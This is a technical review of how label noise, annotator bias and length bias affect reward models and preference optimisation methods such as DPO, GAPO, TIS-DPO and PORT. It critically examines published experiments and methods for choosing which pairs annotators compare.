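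A reward model can learn such a bias from very few labels. The researchers removed all examples with lists from a training set of about 71,600 pairs, and the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time, close to neutral. They then added pairs in which the response with a list always won, and the preference for lists rose to 77.5% when these pairs made up 0.7% of the data. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Flipping 0.7% of labels at random would shrink the learned margins by only a few percent on most pairs. Consistent errors do far more damage because the reward model can predict them from the text.

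### The response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model

Reward models trained on human comparisons often give higher scores to longer responses. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, studied this with OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-ranked conversations. In their test set, the chosen response was longer in 59.78% of pairs, so a model could get almost 60% right by always picking the longer one. They trained six ordinary reward models and tested them in four ways:

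| Test | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56–64% |
| Prompt replaced with "empty prompt" | 58–65% |
| Prompt replaced with an unrelated prompt | 56–64% |
| Pairs rewritten to balance length | 54–61% |

The models did about as well without the right prompt as with it, and their scores rose almost linearly with length. For the last test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair twice while keeping the meaning similar. The chosen response was shorter than the rejected one in one version and longer in the other, so always picking the longer response would be right only half the time.

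Cai and colleagues see these results as compelling evidence of length bias. The models clearly relied on features that have little to do with the question, but length is probably not the only one. If they had relied on length alone, their accuracy would have fallen to 50% on the balanced pairs, but on average it fell only from about 60% to 58%. Clear writing and correct grammar can also make a response look better when it is judged without the prompt.

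Their remedy, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, compares the same response under two prompts instead of two responses to the same prompt. If the chosen response has 120 words, for example, the researchers add a length instruction that it breaks, such as "answer in 80 words or less", and train the reward model to score the response higher with the original prompt than with the new one. For the rejected response, they add a length instruction that it follows and train the model to score it higher with the instruction than without.

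Let x be the original prompt, x₁ the prompt whose length limit the chosen response breaks, and x₂ the prompt whose limit the rejected response follows. The added loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected)),

where λ sets the weight of the second part. Each comparison has the same response on both sides, so the model can't lower this loss by giving longer responses higher scores. It has to check the response's length against the instruction. The researchers hoped that a model which learns to treat length as something a prompt can ask for would stop using it as a general sign of quality.

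Both parts are necessary. With only the first, the model can learn that any length instruction lowers the score, and with only the second, it can learn that any length instruction raises the score. Accuracy on the length-balanced pairs was 70–73% with both parts and 50–59% with either alone. ODIN, an earlier method that tries to separate length from quality, reached 56–68%.

The new reward models also gave steadier scores when GPT-4o rewrote the same answer at three different lengths, whereas ordinary models gave higher scores to the longer versions. The researchers then used the Qwen2.5-7B reward models to train a smaller language model with reinforcement learning. Its average response length was 597 with the ordinary reward model and 277 with the new one. An automated judge preferred its answers to the starting model's 40% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 49% with the new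 one. The shorter answers were therefore not worse, but even the new reward model didn't improve the language model beyond its starting point on this measure.

The method leaves the human labels unchanged, but adding its extra comparisons to the training data produced much less length bias. This suggests that part of the length bias in reward models comes from how they learn. However, GPT-4o wrote the balanced test pairs, so the gain in accuracy may differ for responses written by people or other models.

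### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

If annotators make independent mistakes, a majority vote becomes more reliable as more people label the pair. If most of them share a bias, it can become less reliable. Suppose the shorter response is truly better by 0.5 points, but annotators act as if the longer one had a bonus of 1 point. Each annotator then prefers the longer response with probability σ(0.5) = 62%. The table shows how often the majority picks the wrong response, with and without the bonus:

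| Labels per pair | With the length bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 11 | 80% | 20% |
| 101 | 99% | 1% |

Collecting more labels per pair doesn't remove annotators' bias toward longer responses. It gives a more precise estimate of their average preference, which includes that bias. Collecting more pairs doesn't remove it either, since a reward model trained on such labels will learn to reward length as well as quality.

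Collecting labels from more annotators averages out differences in how much they like length, but not any preference for length they share. Annotators can therefore disagree about verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in the samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and still prefer long answers overall. Repeated labels from a single AI judge are even less useful, because every label has that judge's own bias.

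### When longer answers really are better

A preference for longer responses is an error only if it is stronger than their content justifies. A longer answer may be the correct choice because it covers an exception, explains a step or gives an example that the reader needs, so a method that removes every link between length and reward would create new mistakes. Cai and colleagues make a similar point about earlier methods, noting that length is part of quality when a prompt asks for a long or a short answer.

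Longer responses win more often in the human data from LMSYS-Arena, OpenAssistant and PARIKSHA, but the responses also differed in content, which weakens the evidence that length itself sways people. The tests that held content roughly constant used AI judges or reward models. They show that such models can overrate length, but they don't show how often human annotators choose a padded answer over an equally informative short one.

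Correct labels can also produce a length-biased reward model, so the bias alone doesn't prove that length swayed the annotators. If the longer response is truly better in 60% of training pairs, a reward model that judges content poorly can improve its accuracy by favouring length. It will then also give padded responses higher scores, even if no annotator preferred padding.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can amplify a genuine human preference for a format far beyond what people wanted, because a language model can usually change the format of its answers more easily than it can improve their content. The same reasoning applies to length. A 300-word answer may deserve to beat a 150-word answer, but the language model can then earn more reward by writing 600 words, a length that the annotators may never have judged.

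## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers add errors deliberately to measure their effect. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of pairs, train a model on the result, and test it on pairs they didn't swap. They repeat this at several flip rates to see how much each rate harms the model.

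Nobody deliberately flipped the labels on the "clean" test pairs, but those labels can still contain original errors. If 20% of them are wrong, a model that ranks every pair correctly scores 80%, and one that ranks 75% of pairs correctly scores 65%. The training labels contain original errors too, and flipping a wrong label corrects it. In a dataset with 20% errors, flipping a random 30% of labels leaves 38% of them wrong, not the 50% you would get by adding the two rates.

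### Whether people notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, first tested whether annotators would notice if someone swapped their choice for an option they had rejected. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness. Psychologists demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces, where people caught only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogues. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They objected in only 18 of these 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

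Not everyone who stayed silent was fooled. The justification matched the response the person had chosen in 34.5% of the trials, matched the swapped one in 21%, and was too vague to tell in 35.5%. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Inattention to the second page or reluctance to complain therefore probably explains some of the 91%.

Participants made their choices before the swap, and in ordinary annotation those choices become the labels, so the 91% doesn't measure how often labels are flipped. The experiment is relevant to a different kind of error, in which software mixes up the responses after people have chosen. Asking annotators to justify their choices would rarely expose this error. Wu mentions a real case, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and the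 bug was found only through manual inspection months after the dataset's release.

The participants' original choices are more informative about label quality. They matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. The agreement formula from the previous section would give a flip rate of about a third, but the formula counts ordinary disagreement about close pairs as error.

Wu also ran a version of the test on fifteen AI judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. After a judge had explained its choice, the next message calmly said it had made the opposite choice. Nine of the judges accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only a label and no explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The judges gave way much more often under open pressure, in a median of 91% of trials, when they were told that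 the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. A developer who collects each AI label in a single request avoids both situations, so these rates don't describe the labels in existing datasets.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In the second part of the study, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs after randomly swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

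According to a curve that Wu fitted to the results, the average reward margin fell to half its original value at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much more slowly:

| Labels swapped | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

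The shift formula of Liang and colleagues predicts this difference between margins and accuracy, since random flips shrink margins but the majority of labels still favor the right response. It also predicts that a margin of 1 halves when 24% of labels flip, a margin of 2 at 20%, and a margin of 4 at 11%. DeBERTa's halving point of 16.3% fits this pattern.

Gemma's 32.6% doesn't fit the formula, under which every margin has lost at least half its size by 25%. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models with different designs and training settings can't establish a trend with size. The formula applies to any model that fully fits the labels, whatever its size, so the result suggests that Gemma's margins didn't track the label shares closely after one pass through the data.

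These rates exclude the errors already in Anthropic's data. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels are wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. But if both groups made independent errors at that rate, they would agree on 75–82% of pairs. Agreement of 63% implies that about a quarter of labels are wrong, again counting ordinary disagreement as error. With that starting error rate, about a third of DeBERTa's training labels would be wrong at its halving point.

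The drop in accuracy also understates how many pairs the model ranks differently. With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 20.4% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the version trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, about 12.5% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. With 10% swapped, 11.3% of rankings changed while accuracy barely moved. Some of these changes would happen without any swaps, because two models trained on the same labels with different random seeds also disagree on some pairs.

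These reversals matter when a reward model is used to select responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring one, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The average gain over a random response was 0.335 for the model trained without swapped labels and about zero for the one trained with 50% of labels swapped. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would not have changed any of the picks, so the loss must come from changes in the ranking.

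This test favours the model trained without swaps, because the judge learned from the same labels. Wu also warns that the top score rose with the number of candidates for every reward model, even the one trained on 50% swapped labels. But the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of 4 even if the scores are random.

### Length and close pairs in the same experiment

Wu reports that the correlation between reward and length grew from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.39 with 50% swapped. But the first number is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swapped, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu attributes the fall to scores being compressed toward zero, but shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change a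 correlation.

The rise up to 30% is still informative. Random swaps weaken the evidence for every feature of a good response, but length varies in almost every pair, so a model can still learn about it from weak evidence. The model is more likely to miss subtler qualities that matter in only a few pairs. Random noise would then cause length bias even when the swaps are unrelated to length.

The 50% result needs a different explanation, because labels flipped at that rate contain no information about length or anything else. Any preference for longer responses must come from the network's starting point or from chance. A rank correlation of 0.39 is also much weaker than the paper's description of scores "ordered by length" suggests.

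Wu then chose which 30% of labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins removed nearly all of the signal, while swapping them on the pairs with the largest margins left most of it. DeBERTa changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps and on 23% after the large-margin swaps.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, reversed labels should mislead a reward model far more on wide-gap pairs than on close ones. If two responses differ by 0.2 points, 55% of annotators prefer the better one, and reversing all their labels lowers this to 45%. At a gap of 3, the same reversal lowers it from 95% to 5%. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to learning, but a reversed label produces a larger correction on a wide-gap pair, where the slope of the loss is 0.95, than on a close pair, where it is 0.55. The paper doesn't specify which model supplied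 the margins for the training pairs, so it is hard to tell what kind of pairs each group contained. The result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that errors on close pairs are the most harmful.

### Flips that follow response length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips that depend on response length. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model, on Anthropic's dialogues and flipped labels so that shorter responses won more often. The table shows how often the model's scores put an unaltered test pair in the right order:

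| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 10%, by length | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30%, by length | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr.DPO is a version of DPO that weights each pair to limit the influence of wrong labels. It beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips. When the flips depended on length, it fell below DPO at flip rates of 20% and higher.

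Random flips leave most labels right for every kind of pair, but flips that depend on length can make most labels wrong for some kinds. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs and all the flips occur in those pairs. If 20% of the dataset's labels flip, a third of the labels in that group are wrong. If 40% flip, two-thirds are wrong, and the shorter response is labeled better in 80% of all pairs. A model that always prefers the shorter response would then agree with 80% of its training labels but be right on only 40% of the unaltered test pairs.

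Dr.DPO's 44.9% accuracy looks like a partial version of this failure. A weak signal would more likely leave the model guessing, with accuracy near 50%, so the model has probably learned a rule that is wrong more often than right. If it already favours short responses, correct labels that favour long ones will look like errors, and a method that discounts suspicious labels may discount them.

Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, gives less weight to fragile pairs instead of estimating how likely each label is to be wrong. For each batch, it finds the small change to the model's parameters that would lower the average margin fastest. Pairs whose own margins would fall a lot under this change get less weight.

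Cho and colleagues describe GAPO as the strongest method at length-dependent flip rates of 20% and above, but at 40% it ties with DPO, and both are close to guessing. DPO did worse at 10% length-dependent flips than at 20% or 30%, which suggests that these results can vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the flip rate. With random flips, GAPO never leads Dr.DPO by more than 1 point.

The weights are only weakly related to label errors. In a separate run with 20% of labels flipped at random, Cho and colleagues tracked 2,000 pairs and found that the flipped ones had 16.9% less weight on average by the end of the first pass through the data. This alone reduces the share of training weight on wrong labels from 20% to about 17%. Even among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, about 70% had correct labels. The researchers therefore warn against using the weights to detect errors.

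They also trained Mistral-7B, a larger language model, on UltraFeedback. Without flips, GAPO's length-controlled win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 35.7%, compared with 32.1% for SimPO, the method it builds on. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the rates fell to 27.8% and 25.1%, drops of 7.9 and 7.0 points. GAPO scored higher both times, but this comparison is no evidence that it is less sensitive to wrong labels.

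### Weighting tokens by their estimated reward

Weighting whole pairs assumes that a label is equally reliable for every part of a response. Liu and colleagues weight individual tokens instead, because they think noise is more likely when reward varies within a response. They aim for the "optimal dataset" described earlier, in which all tokens in winning responses have the same expected reward R* and all tokens in losing responses have a lower one.

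They derive the weights by looking for the distribution closest to the real data, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, that has this expected reward. The solution is

ideal probability of a token = real probability / w, where w = k · exp(μ · r).

Here r is the token's reward, k makes the probabilities add up to 1, and μ depends on the chosen R*. In the resulting DPO loss, w multiplies each token's log-ratio.

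The weights used in practice depart from this derivation. Liu and colleagues set μ to 1 for all tokens of winning responses and −1 for all tokens of losing ones. Suppose the next token in a winning response has a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Dividing by w reduces the better token's probability to 12% in the ideal dataset, so the expected reward falls from 0 to −0.76. For a losing response with the same two possibilities, it rises to 0.76. Real winning responses have better tokens to start with, so their expected reward may still be higher than that of losing responses, but the chosen signs always lower it for winning responses and raise it for losing ones, when they should do the opposite.

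A constant μ also fails to equalise the tokens. At a position where every possible token has a reward of 0.5, the expected reward stays at 0.5, while in the example above it drops to −0.76. The weights may still be useful, but they don't recreate the dataset that motivated them.

Nobody observes a token's reward, so TIS-DPO estimates it as log(π⁺/π⁻), where π⁺ is the token's probability under a language model that leans toward good responses and π⁻ is its probability under one that leans toward bad responses. TIS-DPO limits the estimate to between −0.5 and 1.5, which gives tokens in winning responses weights from 0.61 to 4.48. The researchers tried three ways of making the two models. TIS-DPO(P) gives one model contrasting prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". TIS-DPO(S) fine-tunes one copy on the winning responses and another on the losing ones.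 TIS-DPO(D) uses DPO to train one copy on the original labels and another with every label swapped.

The next table compares these versions on LLaMA2-7B, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with its original labels. It shows the share of answers to harmful prompts that the safety model Llama Guard classified as safe.

| Method | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% |
| TIS-DPO with equal weights | 74.9% |
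| TIS-DPO with random weights | 21% |
| TIS-DPO(P) | 75.9% |
| TIS-DPO(S) | 89.6% |
| TIS-DPO(D) | 96.7% |

DPO and TIS-DPO(D) had almost the same helpfulness scores, 7.9 and 8.0, so the safer model didn't simply refuse everything. The equal-weight result shows that the rest of the training objective contributes little, so nearly all the improvement must come from the estimated weights and the extra training needed to produce them.

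The random weights make a poor control. Liu and colleagues drew them from the range −0.5 to 1.5, the limits for the estimated rewards, but the actual weights are exponentials of those rewards and so are always positive. If the draws were spread evenly, a quarter of the tokens had negative weights and pushed training the wrong way, as in CTPD's test with random weights. A better control would shuffle each response's estimated weights among its own tokens, which would keep their sizes but break their connection to the text.

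The gain from estimated weights suggests that differences between tokens contain useful information rather than noise, and that a single label for the whole response uses this information poorly. In a winning response, the method gives the most weight to tokens with high estimated rewards, so tokens contribute less equally to the loss. In one example, safety-related words in the winning response received high weights, as did words promoting dangerous content in the losing one.

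Label errors also affect these weights. In TIS-DPO(D), both contrasting models learn from the same preference data, so random flips make the models more alike and move the weights closer to 1. If many labels favour long or elaborate answers for the wrong reasons, one model will learn that preference and the other its opposite, and the weights will emphasise the tokens that reflect that preference.

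### Weighting tokens by their probability

PORT, the method proposed by Zhu and colleagues, needs no contrasting models. For each batch, it ranks all tokens by the probability that the language model being trained gives them. At position t, it compares the percentile rank of the chosen response's token, F_w, with that of the rejected response's token, F_l, and sets the weight

w_t = γ · exp(−ρ(F_l − F_w)).

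The weight is lower when the rejected token is the more probable of the two, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of label noise. (The caption of their overview figure leaves out the minus sign, which would reverse the effect.)

With the published settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weights can only range from 1.11 to 2.02. Every token counts for more than in ordinary DPO, where the weight is 1, and a token that PORT is supposed to suppress still has more than half the weight of the most trusted one. Multiplying every token's weight by 1.5 has the same effect as raising DPO's constant β by half. Comparing PORT with DPO at that higher β would show how much of any improvement comes from weighting tokens differently.

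Comparing tokens by position is also hard to justify, because once two responses diverge, tokens at the same position are usually unrelated. If one response has 50 tokens and the other has 500, the last 450 tokens of the longer response can only be compared with padding.

Zhu and colleagues derive a different ideal weight, which falls as the pair's flip probability and the size of the token's gradient increase. Both quantities are hard to obtain during training, so they use the difference in ranks instead. Across 8,752 tokens, this difference correlated at 0.45 with the gradient size multiplied by the noise rate, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Their analysis also assumes that swapping the two responses leaves a token's weight unchanged, but in PORT a swap reverses the sign of F_l − F_w, which changes a weight of 1.33 to 1.69, for example.

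When labels are flipped at random, even the ideal weight is guaranteed to reduce distortion from noise only if the flip rate exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the wrong response. An untrained model gives each response a probability of about one half, so early in training this condition fails at any flip rate below 50%, and reducing a pair's weight removes more correct signal than noise.

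Zhu and colleagues tested PORT with random and gap-dependent flips. The table shows the share of safe responses after training on Anthropic's dialogues, for DPO, PORT and SamS, a method that selects pairs during training.

| Flipped labels | DPO | SamS | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 30%, random | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 40%, random | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 40%, gap-dependent | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

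PORT did best in every row and lost the least as random flips became more common. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, PORT reached the highest average reward. With 30% of labels flipped, LLaMA2-7B scored 3.82 with PORT, 3.68 with SamS and 2.66 with DPO. The lead over SamS is smaller than PORT's standard deviation of 0.23 across three runs, though PORT also had a higher win rate (67.6% against 64.8%). With Qwen3-4B, SamS had a slightly higher win rate than PORT (53.8% against 53.6%).

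Gap-dependent flips hurt the robust methods more than random flips did, probably because errors on close pairs are harder to detect. DPO did equally badly with both. The DPO result is hard to reconcile with Wu's finding that swapping close pairs is far more destructive, since gap-dependent flips also fall mostly on such pairs. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to resolve this. For example, Wu reversed every label in the group with the smallest margins, while Zhu and colleagues only made flips more likely there.

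The training curves suggest why PORT helps. With PORT, the loss fell much faster on pairs that the language model could already separate well before preference training than on other pairs, while with DPO it fell at nearly the same speed on both. PORT therefore gives more influence to labels that agree with the model's existing probabilities. This protects it from random mistakes but also makes it slower to learn from correct labels that contradict the model. For instance, if the model assigns a higher probability to a fluent falsehood than to an awkward correct answer, PORT will give less weight to the tokens that could correct this.

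### Artificial flips and human errors

A random flip can turn an obviously bad response into the chosen one, which a careful annotator would rarely do. Human mistakes are more likely on close pairs, on long texts and where annotators share a bias. Gap-dependent and length-dependent flips resemble these mistakes more closely, but both follow a rule that the researcher picked. A method can look robust because it suits that rule. FA-DPO, the method by Xu and colleagues that estimates a flip rate for each pair, had this advantage in its own tests.

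The length-dependent flips in the GAPO experiments also bias the labels toward shorter responses, whereas annotators in real data tend to favour longer ones. In the earlier example, the model that always prefers the shorter response scores 40%, an obvious failure, but one that always prefers the longer response would score 60%, about as well as many of the models in these experiments. A bias toward long answers could therefore harm a reward model as much as the reverse bias while barely showing in its accuracy.

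Only Wu trained separate reward models. Cho and colleagues did the nearest equivalent, measuring how well a language model's own scores rank pairs. The main results for TIS-DPO and PORT are about the text their trained language models write. Better text can come from better handling of wrong labels, a larger effective β, or additional training, so those gains don't necessarily mean a more accurate reward model.

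Flipping labels also can't test the bound on order reversal from response length and token-reward range. The bound limits how often the response expected to be better turns out worse, but these experiments set the share of wrong labels by hand, so that share doesn't depend on length or reward range. A direct test would let the errors arise on their own. Researchers could sample many pairs from a stronger and a weaker language model, hold the average quality gap constant, and count how often the weaker model's response is better as the length or the spread of token rewards changes. They would also need a trusted way to score individual tokens, which whole-response labels don't provide.

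## Choosing what annotators compare

People who collect real preference data can't set the share of wrong labels, as researchers do in experiments with flipped labels, but they can choose which two texts an annotator compares. They can pick pairs that differ clearly in quality, control the length of the responses, or ask for judgements on parts of a response.

Ordinary comparisons are cheap, and each option has to be weighed against that price. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward-model quality, paid annotators $0.05 per sample and expected each sample to take 20 seconds. At those rates, 60,000 labels cost $3,000 and take about 330 hours. Long texts are much more expensive to judge. Experts took 45 to 50 minutes, for example, to judge a set of three research reports.

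### Selecting pairs with a wide gap

A wider gap between two responses reduces both order reversals and the flips that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The bound on order reversal depends on the square of the gap, so doubling the gap lowers the bound as much as making both responses four times as long. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the gap from 1 to 2 cuts the share of labels that favor the worse response from 27% to 12%.

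People seem to be more consistent about pairs they see as clearly different. When annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons, they made the same choice 74% of the time if their first preference was strong and 59% of the time if it was slight. The sample was small, so this difference could be due to chance.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested selection by gap on Anthropic's dialogues. They trained a first reward model on about 120,000 pairs and calculated each pair's preference difference, the absolute difference between the scores of its two responses. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest differences, keeping between 40% and 90% of the data, and on random subsets of the same sizes as controls. They used each reward model to train a language model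 with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 compared that model's answers to 512 prompts with the dataset's preferred responses. The table shows how often the language model's answers won.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

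The researchers picked the best share of pairs for each model after seeing these results, which makes the gains look larger. Mistral's win rate was also 4.5 points higher with a random 60% of the pairs than with all of them, so win rates can move by several points for reasons unrelated to the gap. The 5-point gain for OpenLLaMA is therefore in doubt, but the gains of about 10 points for the other two models are harder to dismiss.

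The filtered reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average of σ(margin), improved, but this measure usually rises when margins widen, even if no ranking changes. In reinforcement learning, wider margins change the language model more unless the researchers rescale the scores, so some of the language model's improvement may come from stronger training. Multiplying the full-data reward model's scores by a constant would have tested this.

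Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the filter. They compare the loss on a single label with the loss averaged over many annotators, a share p of whom prefer the better response. If the label is correct and the margin is Δ, the two losses differ by (1 − p)Δ. The researchers average the square of this difference as if p and Δ were unrelated, and conclude that p should be high and similar across pairs. But they define p as σ(Δ), so the squared difference for a pair is

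(σ(−Δ) · Δ)².

This is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.07 at 1, 0.06 at 2 and 0.005 at 4. When the scores are equal, the loss is the same whichever response wins, so the closest pairs contribute almost nothing. The argument is therefore not a reason to drop them.

Lin and colleagues report an experiment in a footnote that suggests a better reason. When they kept the pairs with the smallest differences instead, the resulting reward models were right less than half the time. Training on random labels would give about 50%, so these pairs probably include many labels that contradict the usual pattern. This could be because the first reward model had trained on the same pairs. If its general rules favoured A by 1 point but the label favoured B, training would pull the difference toward zero. The filter would then remove wrong labels as well as close pairs, but it couldn't remove wrong labels if the pairs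 had not been labelled yet.

### Estimated gaps and missing hard cases

Lin and colleagues filtered pairs that people had already labelled, so they did not reduce the amount of annotation needed. To do that, a collector would have to score the responses in unlabelled pairs with an existing reward model and show annotators only the pairs whose two scores differ widely.

When a reward model estimates a very wide gap between two responses, the true gap is usually smaller. Suppose the true gaps and the model's errors are both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Pairs with an estimated gap of 3 then have an average true gap of 1.5. Annotators would prefer the lower-scored response about 20% of the time, compared with 5% if the true gap were 3.

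A reward model's scores can also fail to reflect disagreement between annotators, as Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences*, so a filter based on those scores would keep many divided pairs. Decision times from a pilot round may not identify close pairs reliably either, even though such pairs should take longer to judge. *ResponseRank* found that decision time was a weak signal of preference strength in its data, even when times were compared only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length.

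Lin and colleagues checked their estimates by asking GPT-4 to label 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for over half of them, and the researchers report 83% agreement with the dataset's labels. In the fifth with the smallest differences, it gave the same answer every time for fewer than 40% of pairs, and agreement with the labels was below 50%. This is weak evidence that people would agree on the selected pairs, because a single judge can repeat a mistake 12 times. The pairs also came from the reward model's training data, so its scores may partly reflect the labels.

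Strict selection also removes the hard cases. Lin and colleagues generally got worse results when they kept fewer than 50–60% of the pairs, and they suspect that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference. Hard cases matter more during reinforcement learning, because once a language model has learned to avoid obvious mistakes, its responses are closer in quality.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, question whether collectors should try to maximise agreement. Annotators in the paper split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and were unanimous on another. The split vote is still informative, because a reward model can learn from it that the two summaries deserve similar scores. But that information comes from the 22 votes together, since a single label would only record one of the summaries as better.

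*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects to selecting by score gap for a different reason. If the language model already prefers the right response, another clear example teaches it little. The researchers instead select pairs that would cause a large update to the model, and report cutting computation by a factor of three without losing performance. However, their labels came from a reward model. With human labels, a mistake on an easy pair would also cause a large update, so the same method could favour mislabelled pairs.

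### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Some prompts rarely produce responses that differ in quality. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, give the example "Are you an AI assistant?", to which most answers are some version of yes. They remove such prompts before anyone labels the responses, which can reduce annotation work.

For each prompt, a language model writes five responses and a reward model scores them. The score difference of each pair then gives a Bradley-Terry probability p. The prompt's preference variance (PVar) is

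PVar = average of (p − ½)² over all pairs.

The mean of p is one half because each pair counts in both orders. A pair with a gap of 0.5 contributes 0.015 to the average, and one with a gap of 2 contributes 0.145. A high PVar therefore means most of the responses differ clearly in quality. Lin and colleagues recommend a *low* variance in p, but this also favours wide gaps because they always put the better response first and compare pairs across the whole dataset.

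A simpler measure would be the difference between the best and the worst score. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 have a larger difference than 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but a lower PVar (0.10 against 0.13), because most pairs in the first set are ties. PVar is therefore less sensitive than the difference to one badly scored response.

Guo and colleagues state a theorem that limits the size of the DPO update for a prompt to a constant times PVar^(1/3), where the preference probabilities p come from the model being trained. Taken literally, this can't hold at the start of training. DPO normally begins with a model identical to its reference model, so every implicit score is zero, every p is one half and PVar is zero. The theorem would then allow no update, so DPO could never learn. The idea makes more sense if p describes annotators' preferences instead. If people are evenly split on every pair of responses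 to a prompt, the updates from their labels largely cancel out.

The measured gains from selecting prompts by PVar are small. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the half of each dataset's prompts with the highest PVar, a random half, or the half with the lowest. Training on Chatbot Arena prompts gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%, respectively. Training on UltraFeedback prompts gave 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%. On two other datasets, selection by PVar beat selection by the largest score difference by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The researchers write that this lead widens with the smallest of their three reward models, but on this measure it was largest with the middle-sized one.

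In Guo and colleagues' most striking result, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. They describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them. They also didn't test a random 10%, so the smaller dataset may have done better only because it involved less training.

Applying this selection to 60,000 prompts would save 54,000 labels, or $2,700 at five cents each, but would require generating 300,000 responses. The saving would be much larger for texts that need expert readers. All these experiments used DPO to train language models, so they don't show whether training on high-variance prompts makes a separate reward model more accurate.

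### Matching, capping and truncating responses

If two responses have the same length, summed and average scores rank them the same way, and annotators' preference for longer answers can't favour either one. Matching lengths doesn't change how much each token's reward varies, so their order can still be reversed.

A collector can match lengths by generating several responses to each prompt and showing annotators the two closest in length, which takes extra computing but no extra labels. If the logarithm of response length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4, two random responses to the same prompt are within 10% of each other in length about 13% of the time, but a set of five contains such a pair for roughly three prompts in four.

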